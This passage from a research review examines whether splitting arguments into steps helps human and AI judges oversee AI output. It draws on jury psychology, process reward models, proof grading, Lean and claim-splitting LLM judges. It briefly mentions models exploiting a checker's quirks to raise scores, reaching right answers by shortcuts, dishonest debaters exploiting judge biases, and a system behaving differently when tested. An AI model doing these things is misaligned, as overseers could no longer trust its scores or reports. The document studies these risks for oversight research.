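Recognising the biased style may have helped judges resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges of altered debates. But judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdicts, and people may be reluctant to call the side they have just chosen biased. Judges also reported noticing bias in 49% of the plain debates, almost as often as in the altered ones (55%).

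Splitting the argument would probably weaken the effect of some of these features. A judge who sees only one claim can't be impressed by the length of the whole speech or by how often it returns to its opening. Technical language would remain, because it is part of each claim. A judge might catch a fallacy more easily when asked whether one particular step follows. The exception is a false dilemma, which offers two possibilities and ignores the rest, because the judge would have to think of the missing ones.

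### The same testimony in a different order

The order of testimony can have a much larger effect. Pennington and Hastie tested this in an experiment first reported in 1987 and published in full in 1988. They had 130 students listen to a hundred sentences from a murder trial, fifty for the prosecution and fifty for the defence. The material included a police officer's report of loud voices from the direction of a bar (quoted in OnFiction's *Juries and Stories*, 2011). Each side's sentences came either in the order the events happened (story order) or in the order witnesses described them at the real trial (witness order). The prosecution always went first.

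| Share voting guilty | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Rearranging the same hundred sentences moved the conviction rate from 31% to 78%. With only about 32 students in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the 47-point gap is too large to dismiss. The students also rated a side's case as stronger when it came in story order. According to the story model, this is because they could more easily turn the testimony into a story. The experiment shows that the students were responding to something besides the evidence, but it had no correct verdict, so it can't show that story order favours falsehood.

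Hastie describes a related experiment in which an opening statement previewed one side's story. Mock jurors convicted 75% of the time after a preview of the prosecution's story and 40% after a preview of the defence's.

Local checks remove most of this effect, because a single sentence has no order. But they also hide the related testimony that, as Hastie and Pennington argue, gives a statement its meaning. Order would matter again when somebody reads all the subclaims together and decides what to conclude from them. A protocol could at least stop the debaters from choosing that order, for example by listing both sides' subclaims by date.

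### The last word

Splitting a judgment over time can create an order effect. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. The case had four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some participants estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, and others only after each set of four.

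Among people who answered after every piece of evidence, the final estimate averaged 67% if the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% if the defence's did. Among those who answered after each set, the order made no significant difference. In a second study, 93 people judged the earlier set piece by piece and the later set all at once. Their final estimates averaged 61% and 55% for the two orders, again not a significant difference.

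The people who answered after every piece of evidence were nevertheless quite consistent. Qiao and Lagnado asked them how likely each piece would be if the defendant was guilty and if she was innocent, then used their answers to calculate what each person's next estimate should be. The real estimates were close to the calculated ones. People who judged whole sets of evidence were less consistent. When the defence's evidence came last, they put the probability of guilt at 50%, although their own ratings implied 63%.

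Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order, so if people updated correctly but reached different conclusions when the order changed, their ratings of the evidence probably depended on what they had already read. This would resemble the coherence shifts that Holyoak and Simon found. Asking one judge for a running verdict after each step therefore risks favouring whoever speaks last. A method avoids this problem if it gives each piece of evidence to a new judge who hasn't seen the others.

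Other research on order conflicts with this. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, D. C. Pennington (1982; not the co-author of the story model) found the most guilty verdicts when the strongest witnesses for guilt came first. In a mock trial described in Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, halfway through, people who had seen only evidence of guilt leaned strongly towards conviction, but the effect had faded by the end. Researchers can't yet tell debate designers which speaking position is better.

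### Nine arguments or three

In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo had students read three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for a compulsory examination before graduation. Some students believed that the examination would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, when it wouldn't affect them.

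Students with nothing at stake agreed more when there were nine arguments, and the quality of the arguments made little difference. For students who might have to take the examination, quality mattered instead. Adding strong arguments made the proposal more persuasive to them, while adding weak ones made it less persuasive. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people learn a rule of thumb that length implies strength because, in their experience, good cases tend to be longer and more detailed.

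The effect of the number of arguments isn't equally clear in every study. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, compared two arguments with six and found that the larger number changed the opinions of highly involved readers, which makes sense if the extra arguments were good. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports a 1987 test of three and nine arguments of moderate quality, in which the number had no significant overall effect.

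None of these experiments had a side that was correct. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo defined strong arguments as those that prompt mostly favourable thoughts, so a false but appealing argument would count as strong. So even the careful students were responding to what seemed convincing on reflection, which wasn't necessarily correct. Paid raters who have already judged dozens of AI answers that day are probably more like the students who had nothing at stake.

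Whether splitting a case among judges helps depends on how their judgments are combined. A judge who sees one argument doesn't know whether there are two others or eight, so they can't treat a larger number of arguments as a sign of a stronger case. Under a weakest-link rule, extra arguments can't help a case and may hurt it. But a rule that multiplies likelihood ratios can still favor longer cases, even if no judge is impressed by length. Suppose judges mistake worthless arguments for slightly useful ones and give each a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Starting from even odds, three such arguments raise the claim's estimated probability to 63%, and nine raise it to 84%.

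### Facts that have nothing to do with the question

Extra material can also weaken a case. *The Dilution Effect* (Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, 1981) found that people make less extreme predictions when they receive irrelevant facts along with useful ones. In *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), people predicted a student's grades from how many hours he studied, and adding irrelevant details about his life pulled their predictions towards the average. The effect was larger among people who expected to have to justify their answers, perhaps because they tried harder to use all the information they had. Asking human judges to explain their verdicts may therefore make this mistake worse.

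People seem to average evidence when they should multiply it. Suppose one fact has a likelihood ratio of 8 and two others are irrelevant, with ratios of 1. Starting from even odds, multiplying the ratios gives 8 × 1 × 1 = 8, which makes the claim 89% likely. Averaging them with a geometric mean gives 2 (the cube root of 8), which makes it 67% likely. A debater faced with one damaging fact could exploit this by surrounding it with true but irrelevant ones.

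This is one of the better arguments for factored evaluation. If separate judges rate the three facts correctly and a rule multiplies their ratings, the irrelevant facts don't change the result. A rule that averages the ratings would itself cause dilution, however good the judges were. Separate judges could also make a new mistake, because someone who is asked only whether Ms Hale's love of gardening supports hiring her may assume it matters simply because they were asked.

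Dilution and the number of arguments have opposite effects, so it's hard to predict how a longer argument will affect a judge. It probably depends on whether the judge sees the extra material as further support or as clutter. Longer arguments tended to help in the detective debates, but they added a reason as well as words.

### Listing the possibilities

Supporters of splitting should worry most about the effects that splitting itself can cause. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to list the ways something can fail. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked them to estimate how often each was responsible. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and one called "all other problems". People assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems".

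Another group received a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so these problems now belonged under "all other problems". Based on the first group's estimates, that branch should have risen to 46.8%, but this group gave it only 14.0%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. The shorter tree contained no false statement, so this is an omission error, and it occurred even though one branch explicitly covered everything left out.

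Naming the possibilities that make up a claim also changes how likely people find it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. Students put natural causes at 58%. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. The total for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when it was split into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. Psychologists call this kind of splitting unpacking. Naming the parts reminds people of ways the claim could be true, though a list of unusual examples can make the whole seem less likely.

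Probability estimates can add up to more than 100% even when different people judge each possibility. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a hospital patient to doctors and asked each to estimate the chance of one of four outcomes. The outcomes covered every possibility without overlapping, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the doctors' average estimates added up to 164%.

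Factored cognition requires someone to write such a list every time a question divides into cases. A debater who controls the list could name many ways its own answer might be true and leave the rival answer as one general entry. Rescaling the estimates to add up to 100% does not remove this imbalance. With Tversky and Koehler's figures, natural causes come to 70% after rescaling if the list breaks down only natural causes, and to 52% if it breaks down only unnatural ones. This can happen even when the judges do their best and each individual estimate looks reasonable.

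### One piece at a time

Scientific American's *How People Are Fooled by Evidence* reports that people conclude evidence is stronger when they receive it one piece at a time, an effect that seems even closer to factored evaluation. The underlying study is Whitman and Woodward (2011), *Evidence affects hypothesis judgments more if accumulated gradually than if presented instantaneously*. Participants saw a pond containing a few fish of different colours and two lakes with different mixtures, and rated the probability that the pond's fish had come from one lake rather than the other. The fish in the lakes appeared either all at once or in three groups, one colour at a time.

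Ratings depended more on the strength of the evidence when the fish appeared in groups, whether people gave several ratings along the way or only one at the end. Seeing the evidence gradually was therefore enough to produce the effect.

Gradual presentation may not have misled anyone. Scientific American notes that people in such experiments are usually less sure of their conclusions than the evidence justifies. If so, gradual presentation could bring their ratings closer to the correct probability. It would make ratings less accurate where people are already too confident, as participants were in Recchia and colleagues' research task.

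The effect may also not extend far beyond questions about fish. Schreiner, Rebholz and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Scientific Evidence Presentation Formats Point to a Memory-Sampling Mechanism*, showed 930 Americans the results of fictitious studies about psychological hypotheses. People changed their beliefs more when they saw the results together than one after another, the reverse of what Whitman and Woodward found. Schreiner and colleagues suggest that people store the individual results and retrieve some of them when they answer.

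In either case, the effect arises when one person sees all the evidence. A judge who reads a debate turn by turn could experience it, but Ought's participants mostly judged a single step of an argument. Michael and Garry also found that changing only the order in which witnesses answered questions altered how confident both the witnesses and mock jurors were, as Lewandowsky describes in *The dark side of easy questions*. A debater who decides what the judge checks first might therefore start with points that are easy to confirm.

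### When both sides use the same devices

A supporter of debate can reply that these effects will cancel out. If telling a good story wins votes, both debaters will learn to tell one, and two copies of the same AI model should be about equally good at storytelling. The judge will then be left to decide on the evidence.

Pennington and Hastie's experiment partly supports this. The conviction rate was 59% when both sides' evidence came in story order and 63% when neither side's did, a negligible difference with groups of this size. Khan and colleagues' debates are more encouraging, since more persuasive debaters on both sides made human judges more accurate.

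But each side in the murder trial had fifty sentences that formed a complete story. A dishonest debater can often choose which falsehood to defend, and will presumably choose one that makes a good story, while the honest debater has to defend what happened, which may involve a coincidence or a person with no clear motive. The mock trials with weak defence stories suggest that replying with a poor story may be no better than replying with none.

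The devices may also help one side more than the other. In Tversky and Koehler's figures, listing causes separately multiplied the estimate for natural deaths by 1.26 and the estimate for unnatural deaths by 1.66. After the estimates are rescaled to sum to 100%, natural causes account for 64% if neither side lists its causes and 58% if both do. That gap is much smaller than the one between 70% and 52%, the shares when only the natural or only the unnatural side lists its causes, but listing causes on both sides still helped the less likely answer.

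The order in which evidence is presented may affect confidence even when verdicts balance out. Pennington and Hastie found that jurors who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other jurors, whichever verdict they chose. They hadn't predicted this, and their theory implies that two good stories should leave a juror less certain. The finding would also be a problem for a developer who keeps only the confident verdicts, because story order went with higher confidence in either verdict. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

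Only one side can speak last in a debate, so cancelling the effect of speaking order requires a second debate in which a different judge hears the sides in reverse order. Averaging Qiao and Lagnado's 67% and 48% gives about 58%, which no longer depends on which side spoke last.

An opponent can counter some devices directly, which is better than copying them. If a debater's list of reasons why a car won't start omits the ignition system, the opponent can add it, so the judge doesn't have to notice the gap. An opponent can also name a fallacy or point out that six of nine arguments are irrelevant. A well-ordered story is much harder to object to, because every sentence in it may be true and relevant.

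The detective study didn't test any of this, because it never gave both sides the same feature or let an opponent respond to one. Adding those two conditions would be fairly easy. If the effects cancel, accuracy should be the same when both sides use a feature as when neither does. But the study would need stories that judges can usually solve, because judges who are right 51% of the time are already close to chance, so their accuracy has little room to fall.

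## Checking reasoning one step at a time

Mathematics probably suits local checks best, because a line of algebra is right or wrong however persuasively someone presents it. Developers already use these checks in mathematics to train AI models and to grade what the models write.

### From steps to a score

A developer has a model write its solutions one step per line. People label the lines, and the developer trains another model, a step checker (usually called a process reward model), to predict the labels. The checker estimates the probability that each step is correct, and an aggregation rule combines these probabilities into a score for the solution.

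The usual ways to score a whole solution are to multiply the probabilities that each step is correct or to take the lowest one. Suppose one solution has three steps rated 0.9 each and another has ten steps rated 0.95 each. Multiplying gives 0.73 and 0.60, which favours the short solution, but taking the minimum gives 0.90 and 0.95, which favours the long one. The choice made little difference when Lightman and colleagues had a step checker pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The checker picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum, a difference of three problems.

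Their labelers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and a move towards the solution. They marked it neutral if it met the first three standards but made no progress, and negative otherwise. But the best-scoring method counted neutral steps as positive, which discarded the information about progress. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that step labels generally show whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. Early on, Lightman and colleagues built solutions by repeatedly adding a step that labelers had approved, and many of these solutions got stuck in endless reasonable remarks that hardly advanced them.

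A solution can also pass every check and still not answer the question. Suppose the problem is to find every whole number *n* for which *n*² = 5*n* − 6, and a model writes:

1. If *n* = 2, then *n*² = 4.
2. If *n* = 2, then 5*n* − 6 = 4.
3. So *n* = 2 satisfies the equation.

All three lines are true. If the checker rates each at 0.99, the solution scores 0.97 when we multiply the ratings and 0.99 when we take the lowest. But the solution leaves out half the answer, because *n* = 3 also works (9 = 15 − 6).

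One remedy is to make every solution end with a claim that answers the whole question, here "2 is the only such number". That claim is false, and a checker can catch it by rewriting the equation as (*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) = 0. This is much easier than checking that Ms Hale's letter left nothing out, because in mathematics one can often prove a claim of completeness. But someone still has to compare the last line with the question, and a checker that only tests whether each line follows from the earlier ones won't do that.

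### The first experiments

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison between rewarding answers and rewarding steps, using school-level word problems. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate complete written solutions. They had similar final-answer error rates, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But 19.8% of the first model's correctly answered solutions contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One solution correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

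Annotators compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained an incorrect statement or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test for this work.

The annotators agreed well about solutions to hard training problems, many of which had wrong answers. They picked the same first mistake 92% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.915. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because Uesato and colleagues had used the same problems to remove unreliable annotators. When every solution had the right answer and the annotators had to say whether all the reasoning was correct, they agreed 87% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.34. Most of these solutions were correctly reasoned,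 so annotators who labeled at random, but said "correct" just as often, would have agreed about 80% of the time.

The disagreement affects the headline result. The best model had faulty reasoning in 3.4% of its right-answer solutions, averaged over annotators, but the figure is 6.8% if one annotator's objection is enough and zero if both have to object. People can usually find the mistake in a solution with a wrong answer because they know there is one, but when the answer is right, they have to decide whether an odd sentence or a skipped line counts as a mistake. In one case an annotator marked a solution wrong because of a blank line, and the researchers disagreed.

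Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and much more data, training their checker on about 800,000 labels. They gave labelers the final answer but no reference solution, to avoid favouring one route. Labelers had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. When labeling a solution, they stopped at the first step they marked negative. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the step checker picked a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a checker trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

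The two checkers had learned from different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in smaller experiments that used identical sets. A label on the final answer can show that a solution went wrong, but only a step label shows where. Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers, and Lightman and colleagues think this is because that study had far fewer step labels.

Labelers and the checker both read each step after all the earlier ones, so these results don't show that people or models can judge a step in isolation. Even with that context, the checker missed some errors that depended on earlier lines. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with their original contents. According to the solution,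 there are five ways to exchange the same colour, one for each colour, out of 30 possible outcomes. The error is easy to miss unless one remembers that Bob now has two balls of the colour Alice gave him. There are therefore ten ways, and the probability is 1/3, not 1/6.

### Finding the first mistake

By 2025, AI models were writing olympiad proofs that only experts could check. For the benchmark *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent over 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions. They failed any step that was wrong, lacked enough support or rested on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models that wrote the solutions, got more than half its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions, as one would expect when solutions are long and a single failed step makes the whole solution wrong.

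The researchers then tested 29 AI checkers on three tasks. Each score in the table is the average of a checker's accuracy on sound cases and its accuracy on flawed ones, so a checker that approves everything scores 50%.

| Checker | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Locating the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
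| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% | 66.8% | 41.8% |

A checker counted as rejecting a solution if it rejected any step. It could therefore be right to reject a solution while misidentifying where the mistake was, which helps explain why scores for judging whole solutions are higher than those for locating the mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results imply that it located the first mistake in about half the flawed solutions and reported a mistake in about half the sound ones.

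Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is the only specialised step checker in the table. On ProcessBench, an older and easier benchmark for locating the first mistake, it scored 78.3 on a measure that penalises lopsided performance. On the new problems it scored 37.3. Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers tended to approve nearly every step. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best checkers now, but the drop between benchmarks is a reason not to trust a checker on problems harder than those used to test it.

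Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight research has measured only whether judges reject bad solutions, not whether they find the flaw. A judge who rejects solutions for the wrong reasons may do well on one set of problems and badly on another. Their test cases include arguments with the correct conclusion that a program is faulty but a wrong description of the fault, so researchers can test directly whether judges are rejecting solutions for the wrong reasons.

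### Reading a proof whole or in modules

A grader can instead read the whole proof and give it a mark. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced an automatic grader for olympiad proofs that used a reference solution and marking guidelines, but the paper still relied on human experts for its main results. By October 2026, *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) had reported that a similar grader agreed with a panel of olympiad medallists on 48 of 50 proofs about whether the proof solved the problem. The grader gave the other two proofs zero, while the panel gave them 5 and 7 out of 7. Whenever the scores differed, the grader's was lower. This agreement is impressive, but the grader had a correct solution to compare each proof with, which a supervisor won't have for a problem nobody has solved.

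Graders who mark a whole proof can decide how much a fault matters. *QEDBENCH* (2026) used a scale on which a fundamental logical failure earns 0.25 and an oversight in the exposition earns 0.9. Its 48 experts had to give full marks to any complete proof, even one that took a different approach from the reference. The grading instructions in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) direct an AI grader to treat the marking scheme as advice. This discretion causes some disagreement. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts sometimes gave slightly different partial marks at first, even with a marking scheme, and had to resolve the differences by discussion.

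*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches more directly. An AI model rewrote each proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The same model then checked each module separately, assuming the results that module relied on were true. Another step collected the objections and filtered out those that didn't matter, so a proof wouldn't be rejected over a typo, as it might be under a strict weakest-link rule.

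One example is an attempted proof of an olympiad problem. One lemma establishes that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this result as if it established that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, a reader may remember the earlier result only roughly and miss the change. The module checker was given the exact wording of the earlier result and rejected the later lemma.

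On the Hard2Verify solutions, checking proofs module by module found about 90% of the errors, roughly the same as having the model read the whole proof, but raised fewer false alarms. The advantage was larger on 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, where the modular method also found substantially more of the errors. Barkallah and colleagues suggest this is because AI models get worse as their input grows, and the modules stay short however long the proof is. This is good evidence for splitting proofs, but the rewriting can go wrong. If the model repairs a gap while it rewrites, the checker will approve the repaired proof instead of the original. The researchers therefore added an optional step in which the model compares the two versions and corrects any differences.

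Another way to use the extra computation is to repeat the check. Barkallah and colleagues accepted a proof only if every run accepted it, which catches more errors but also rejects more correct proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found the same trade-off among whole-proof graders. Accepted proofs were more often correct when the vote had to be unanimous, but a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs. The paper also found that the best cheap models matched leading ones on pass-or-fail judgments at 1% to 10% of the cost.

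The two approaches can also be combined. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained checkers to judge every step and then judge the answer separately. This resembles Kahneman's army interview, in which interviewers had to score six traits before giving an overall impression.

### Right answers by the wrong route

A solution can reach the right answer without the reasoning the problem is meant to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied AI solutions that do this by taking a shortcut that also doesn't establish that the answer is right. They gave a step checker 109 of these solutions and 117 that took no shortcut. Only about 42% of the solutions it flagged had taken a shortcut.

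Ren and colleagues point out that a shortcut may contain no wrong step, which explains why the checker passed 14.7% of shortcut solutions. The poor precision comes mostly from the honest solutions. The checker was looking for mistakes, which are common in honest solutions to hard problems, and it flagged 53% of the honest solutions for local slips. These rates would give a precision of 60% in a sample with nearly equal numbers of shortcut and honest solutions, and 42% if about three solutions in ten were shortcuts.

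Judging the solution as a whole was better suited to the task but still far from reliable. A panel of AI judges, asked specifically about shortcuts, agreed with human experts on 75% of solutions and missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had identified. Shortcuts matter to someone who wants to know whether the model can be trusted on the next problem, but not to someone who only needs the answer and can confirm it.

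*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes pilot debates about mathematics in which the judge had to say only whether the final answer was correct. A related difficulty was that models often reached correct answers through illogical steps. The models might have memorised the answers, so the researchers collected olympiad problems released within the previous few months, but models still often got the right answer this way.

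A model can reach a right answer through a bad step, which breaks the link between bad steps and bad answers that the debate depended on. Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right, but 15 of the right answers and all 40 wrong ones rest on a bad step. An honest critic will object to 55 solutions. If the researchers grade the judge by final answers, they will count 15 of those objections as misleading, even though they are true. Training on such grades would teach critics to keep quiet about bad reasoning whenever they expect the answer to be right.

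The main experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids the problem by using code and logic puzzles, but the paper gives two examples of it from the pilot. In one, a critic declared the derivation sound and the arithmetic verified, but the answer, 300, was wrong. In the other, the answer was right but depended on a claim about which sequence was the extreme case, and the critic accepted that claim without verifying it. Neither publication reports how often such cases occurred. Elasky and colleagues propose marking mathematics against a rubric instead, with each item as a separate claim to check.

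The pilot also casts some doubt on how researchers measure step checkers. Lightman and colleagues counted a chosen solution as a success if its final answer was right, so the 78.2% may include solutions with bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had expected this problem to be less common in mathematics than in other subjects, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that a model trained directly on a checker's scores can learn to exploit the checker's systematic quirks, which raises the model's scores without improving its reasoning.

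### How mathematicians read proofs

Experts don't simply check arguments step by step. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber observed eight mathematicians as they judged whether arguments were valid proofs, then interviewed them. They checked individual lines, but not always by deduction. Sometimes they tried a claim on an example and accepted it if they could see why it held. How closely they read also depended on whether they thought a student or a colleague had written the proof.

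For *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs* (2011), Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos then interviewed nine mathematicians about how they read published proofs. The mathematicians described reading line by line, but also breaking a proof into modules and asking how these fit together, and relying on other experts' acceptance of it. On this account, experts often look for the overall structure first and check individual lines later, if at all.

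In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged short proofs. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more than the students did, apparently to work out the unstated reason why one line followed from another. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as the formulas. Inglis and Alcock found no sign that the mathematicians skimmed first, since on average their first pass through a proof took about half of their total reading time.

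In a 2013 reply, Weber and Mejía-Ramos reanalysed the same recordings and concluded that mathematicians frequently did skim before reading closely. An average can hide this, because a few slow first readings will offset several quick ones. The two pairs also disagree about how quick a first reading must be to count as a skim, which eye movements alone can't settle. Readers also have less reason to look for structure first when judging half a page in a laboratory than when opening a forty-page paper.

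Both accounts suggest that a step is hard to check in isolation. If Inglis and Alcock are right, the expert's work is largely to supply the reason that connects one line to the next, so a judge needs at least two lines and enough knowledge to supply that reason. If Weber and Mejía-Ramos are right, experts also want to know what a line is for before they check it. The research on coherence shifts favours the opposite order, in which judges rate the parts before forming a view of the whole. A mathematician who already likes the main idea of a proof may read its details too charitably, although none of these studies tested for that.

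Experts don't always agree either. The mathematicians in the eye-tracking study disagreed about whether some of the short proofs were valid. *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock, 2013) was a follow-up in which 109 mathematicians judged one argument from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and most who had accepted the argument stood by it even after reading another mathematician's objection. The mathematicians had different standards for how much a proof may leave unsaid, much as Uesato and colleagues' annotators seem to have had.

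### What a computer can check

Formal proof languages such as Lean remove this kind of disagreement. The writer has to spell out the proof in enough detail for a program to check every inference by fixed rules, and the program rejects the proof if any inference fails. A weakest-link rule is therefore right for these proofs. Eloquence has no effect on the result, and the program checks the last step of a long proof as reliably as the first.

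When Lean accepts a proof, that establishes the statement as written in Lean. *Turing Agent* (2026) explains that a separate check is needed to confirm that this statement matches the original claim. The two can differ in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who reads "*n* − 5 = 0" will think of *n* = 5, but the equation holds for every natural number *n* from 0 to 5. A theorem may also accidentally assume something impossible, in which case almost anything follows and Lean will accept the proof.

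*Turing Agent* describes two ways to look for such mismatches. If a trusted formal version of the claim already exists, a program can try to prove each version from the other. The two are equivalent if it succeeds, but it may fail only because its search was too limited. If no trusted version exists, two AI judges can compare the formal statement with the original text. The developers of this second method tested it against human reviewers, but it again relies on judges to read two passages and decide whether they mean the same thing.

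In pure mathematics, at least, the judge now has much less to check. A theorem's statement and definitions may take up a page when its proof takes up thousands, and the judge can ignore the proof. This is closer than anything else in the field to what advocates of splitting arguments into steps hope for. The judge still has to decide whether the definitions capture the intended idea, and dividing the proof further won't help with that.

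Formal checking saves people less work when the claim is about the world. A company could write a formal argument that its new AI system is safe, and Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. But one assumption might be that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Lean can't check whether that is true, so people would have to judge it by other means.

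## AI judges that check claims separately or judge the whole answer

When no program can check an answer, developers often have another AI model judge it. AI judges also allow cleaner experiments than people do, because a person judging the same answer twice would remember the first reading. A researcher can have a model judge an answer twice, changing only whether it is told to split the answer into claims or judge it whole.

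### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares the two kinds of judge on three collections of questions. Each judge received a question, a reference answer treated as correct and complete, and a candidate answer, then labeled the candidate as fully, partly or not at all supported by the reference. An accurate candidate that left out something in the reference counted as partly supported.

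The judges worked under four sets of instructions. The first told them to break the candidate into claims and look for each claim in the reference. The second gave them a rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and told them not to split anything. The third told them to break the reference into claims and look for each one in the candidate. The fourth told them to split both the candidate and the reference.

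The differences were largest on ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions that need several answers. One question was when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference answer gives 28 July 1923 for the start of work on the bridge and 26 October 1928 for the start of work on the arch. The candidate answer gave only the 1923 date. When Claude Opus 4.6 split the candidate answer into claims, it called the answer fully supported, because the one claim it found was true. It correctly answered "partly" under the rubric and when it split the reference answer.

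| Judge | Splits the candidate | Uses the rubric | Splits the reference | Splits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

The table gives accuracy on 400 ASQA answers. Half copied the reference word for word, and the other half contained only half of the reference's answers, so a judge that approved everything would score 50%. GPT-4.1 did little better than that when it split the candidate, because it recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers. It recognised 46.5% of them with the rubric and 87% when it split the reference. The judges scored 7 to 16 points lower when they split the candidate than when they used the rubric, and 12 to 21 points higher when they split the reference.

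A list of the claims in an answer doesn't include what the answer omits. If the judge lists the claims in the reference instead, the arch is on the list, and the judge can catch the omission by checking that one claim against the answer. The advance list that would have exposed the gap in Ms Hale's letter works the same way. Which text the judge splits therefore matters more than whether the judge splits the case.

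The rubric mentioned completeness but the original instructions for splitting the candidate answer didn't, which might have explained the gap between them. Zhang therefore rewrote the splitting instructions to ask for "factual accuracy and completeness". On a smaller set of 50 answers, Opus still scored 78% with the rewritten instructions, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the rubric. Reminding the judge about omissions evidently isn't enough if it then works from a list of the answer's claims, which can't include what the answer left out.

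Splitting the candidate answer into claims works well when the error is in something the answer states. TruthfulQA is a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer to that question is that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer is that you drive on the right. Opus rejected the candidate answer when it split it into claims, but called it partly supported when it used the rubric. On TruthfulQA, splitting did at least as well as the rubric for all four judges and significantly better for two, though never by more than about 3 points.

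The output format may have held claim-splitting back. It asked for the verdict before the list of claims, so a judge could have used the list to justify a verdict it had already given. Kahneman's army interviewers worked in the opposite order. The format can't explain why splitting the reference did far better, because that method used the same format, but claim-splitting might do better if the list came first.

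### Which omissions count as faults

Zhang also personally labelled 60 of the answers and disagreed with the official labels on nine. All nine were ASQA answers that left out part of the reference. One gave 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The reference also includes the amendment's passage on 31 January 1865, but someone who asked about ratification would probably be satisfied without it.

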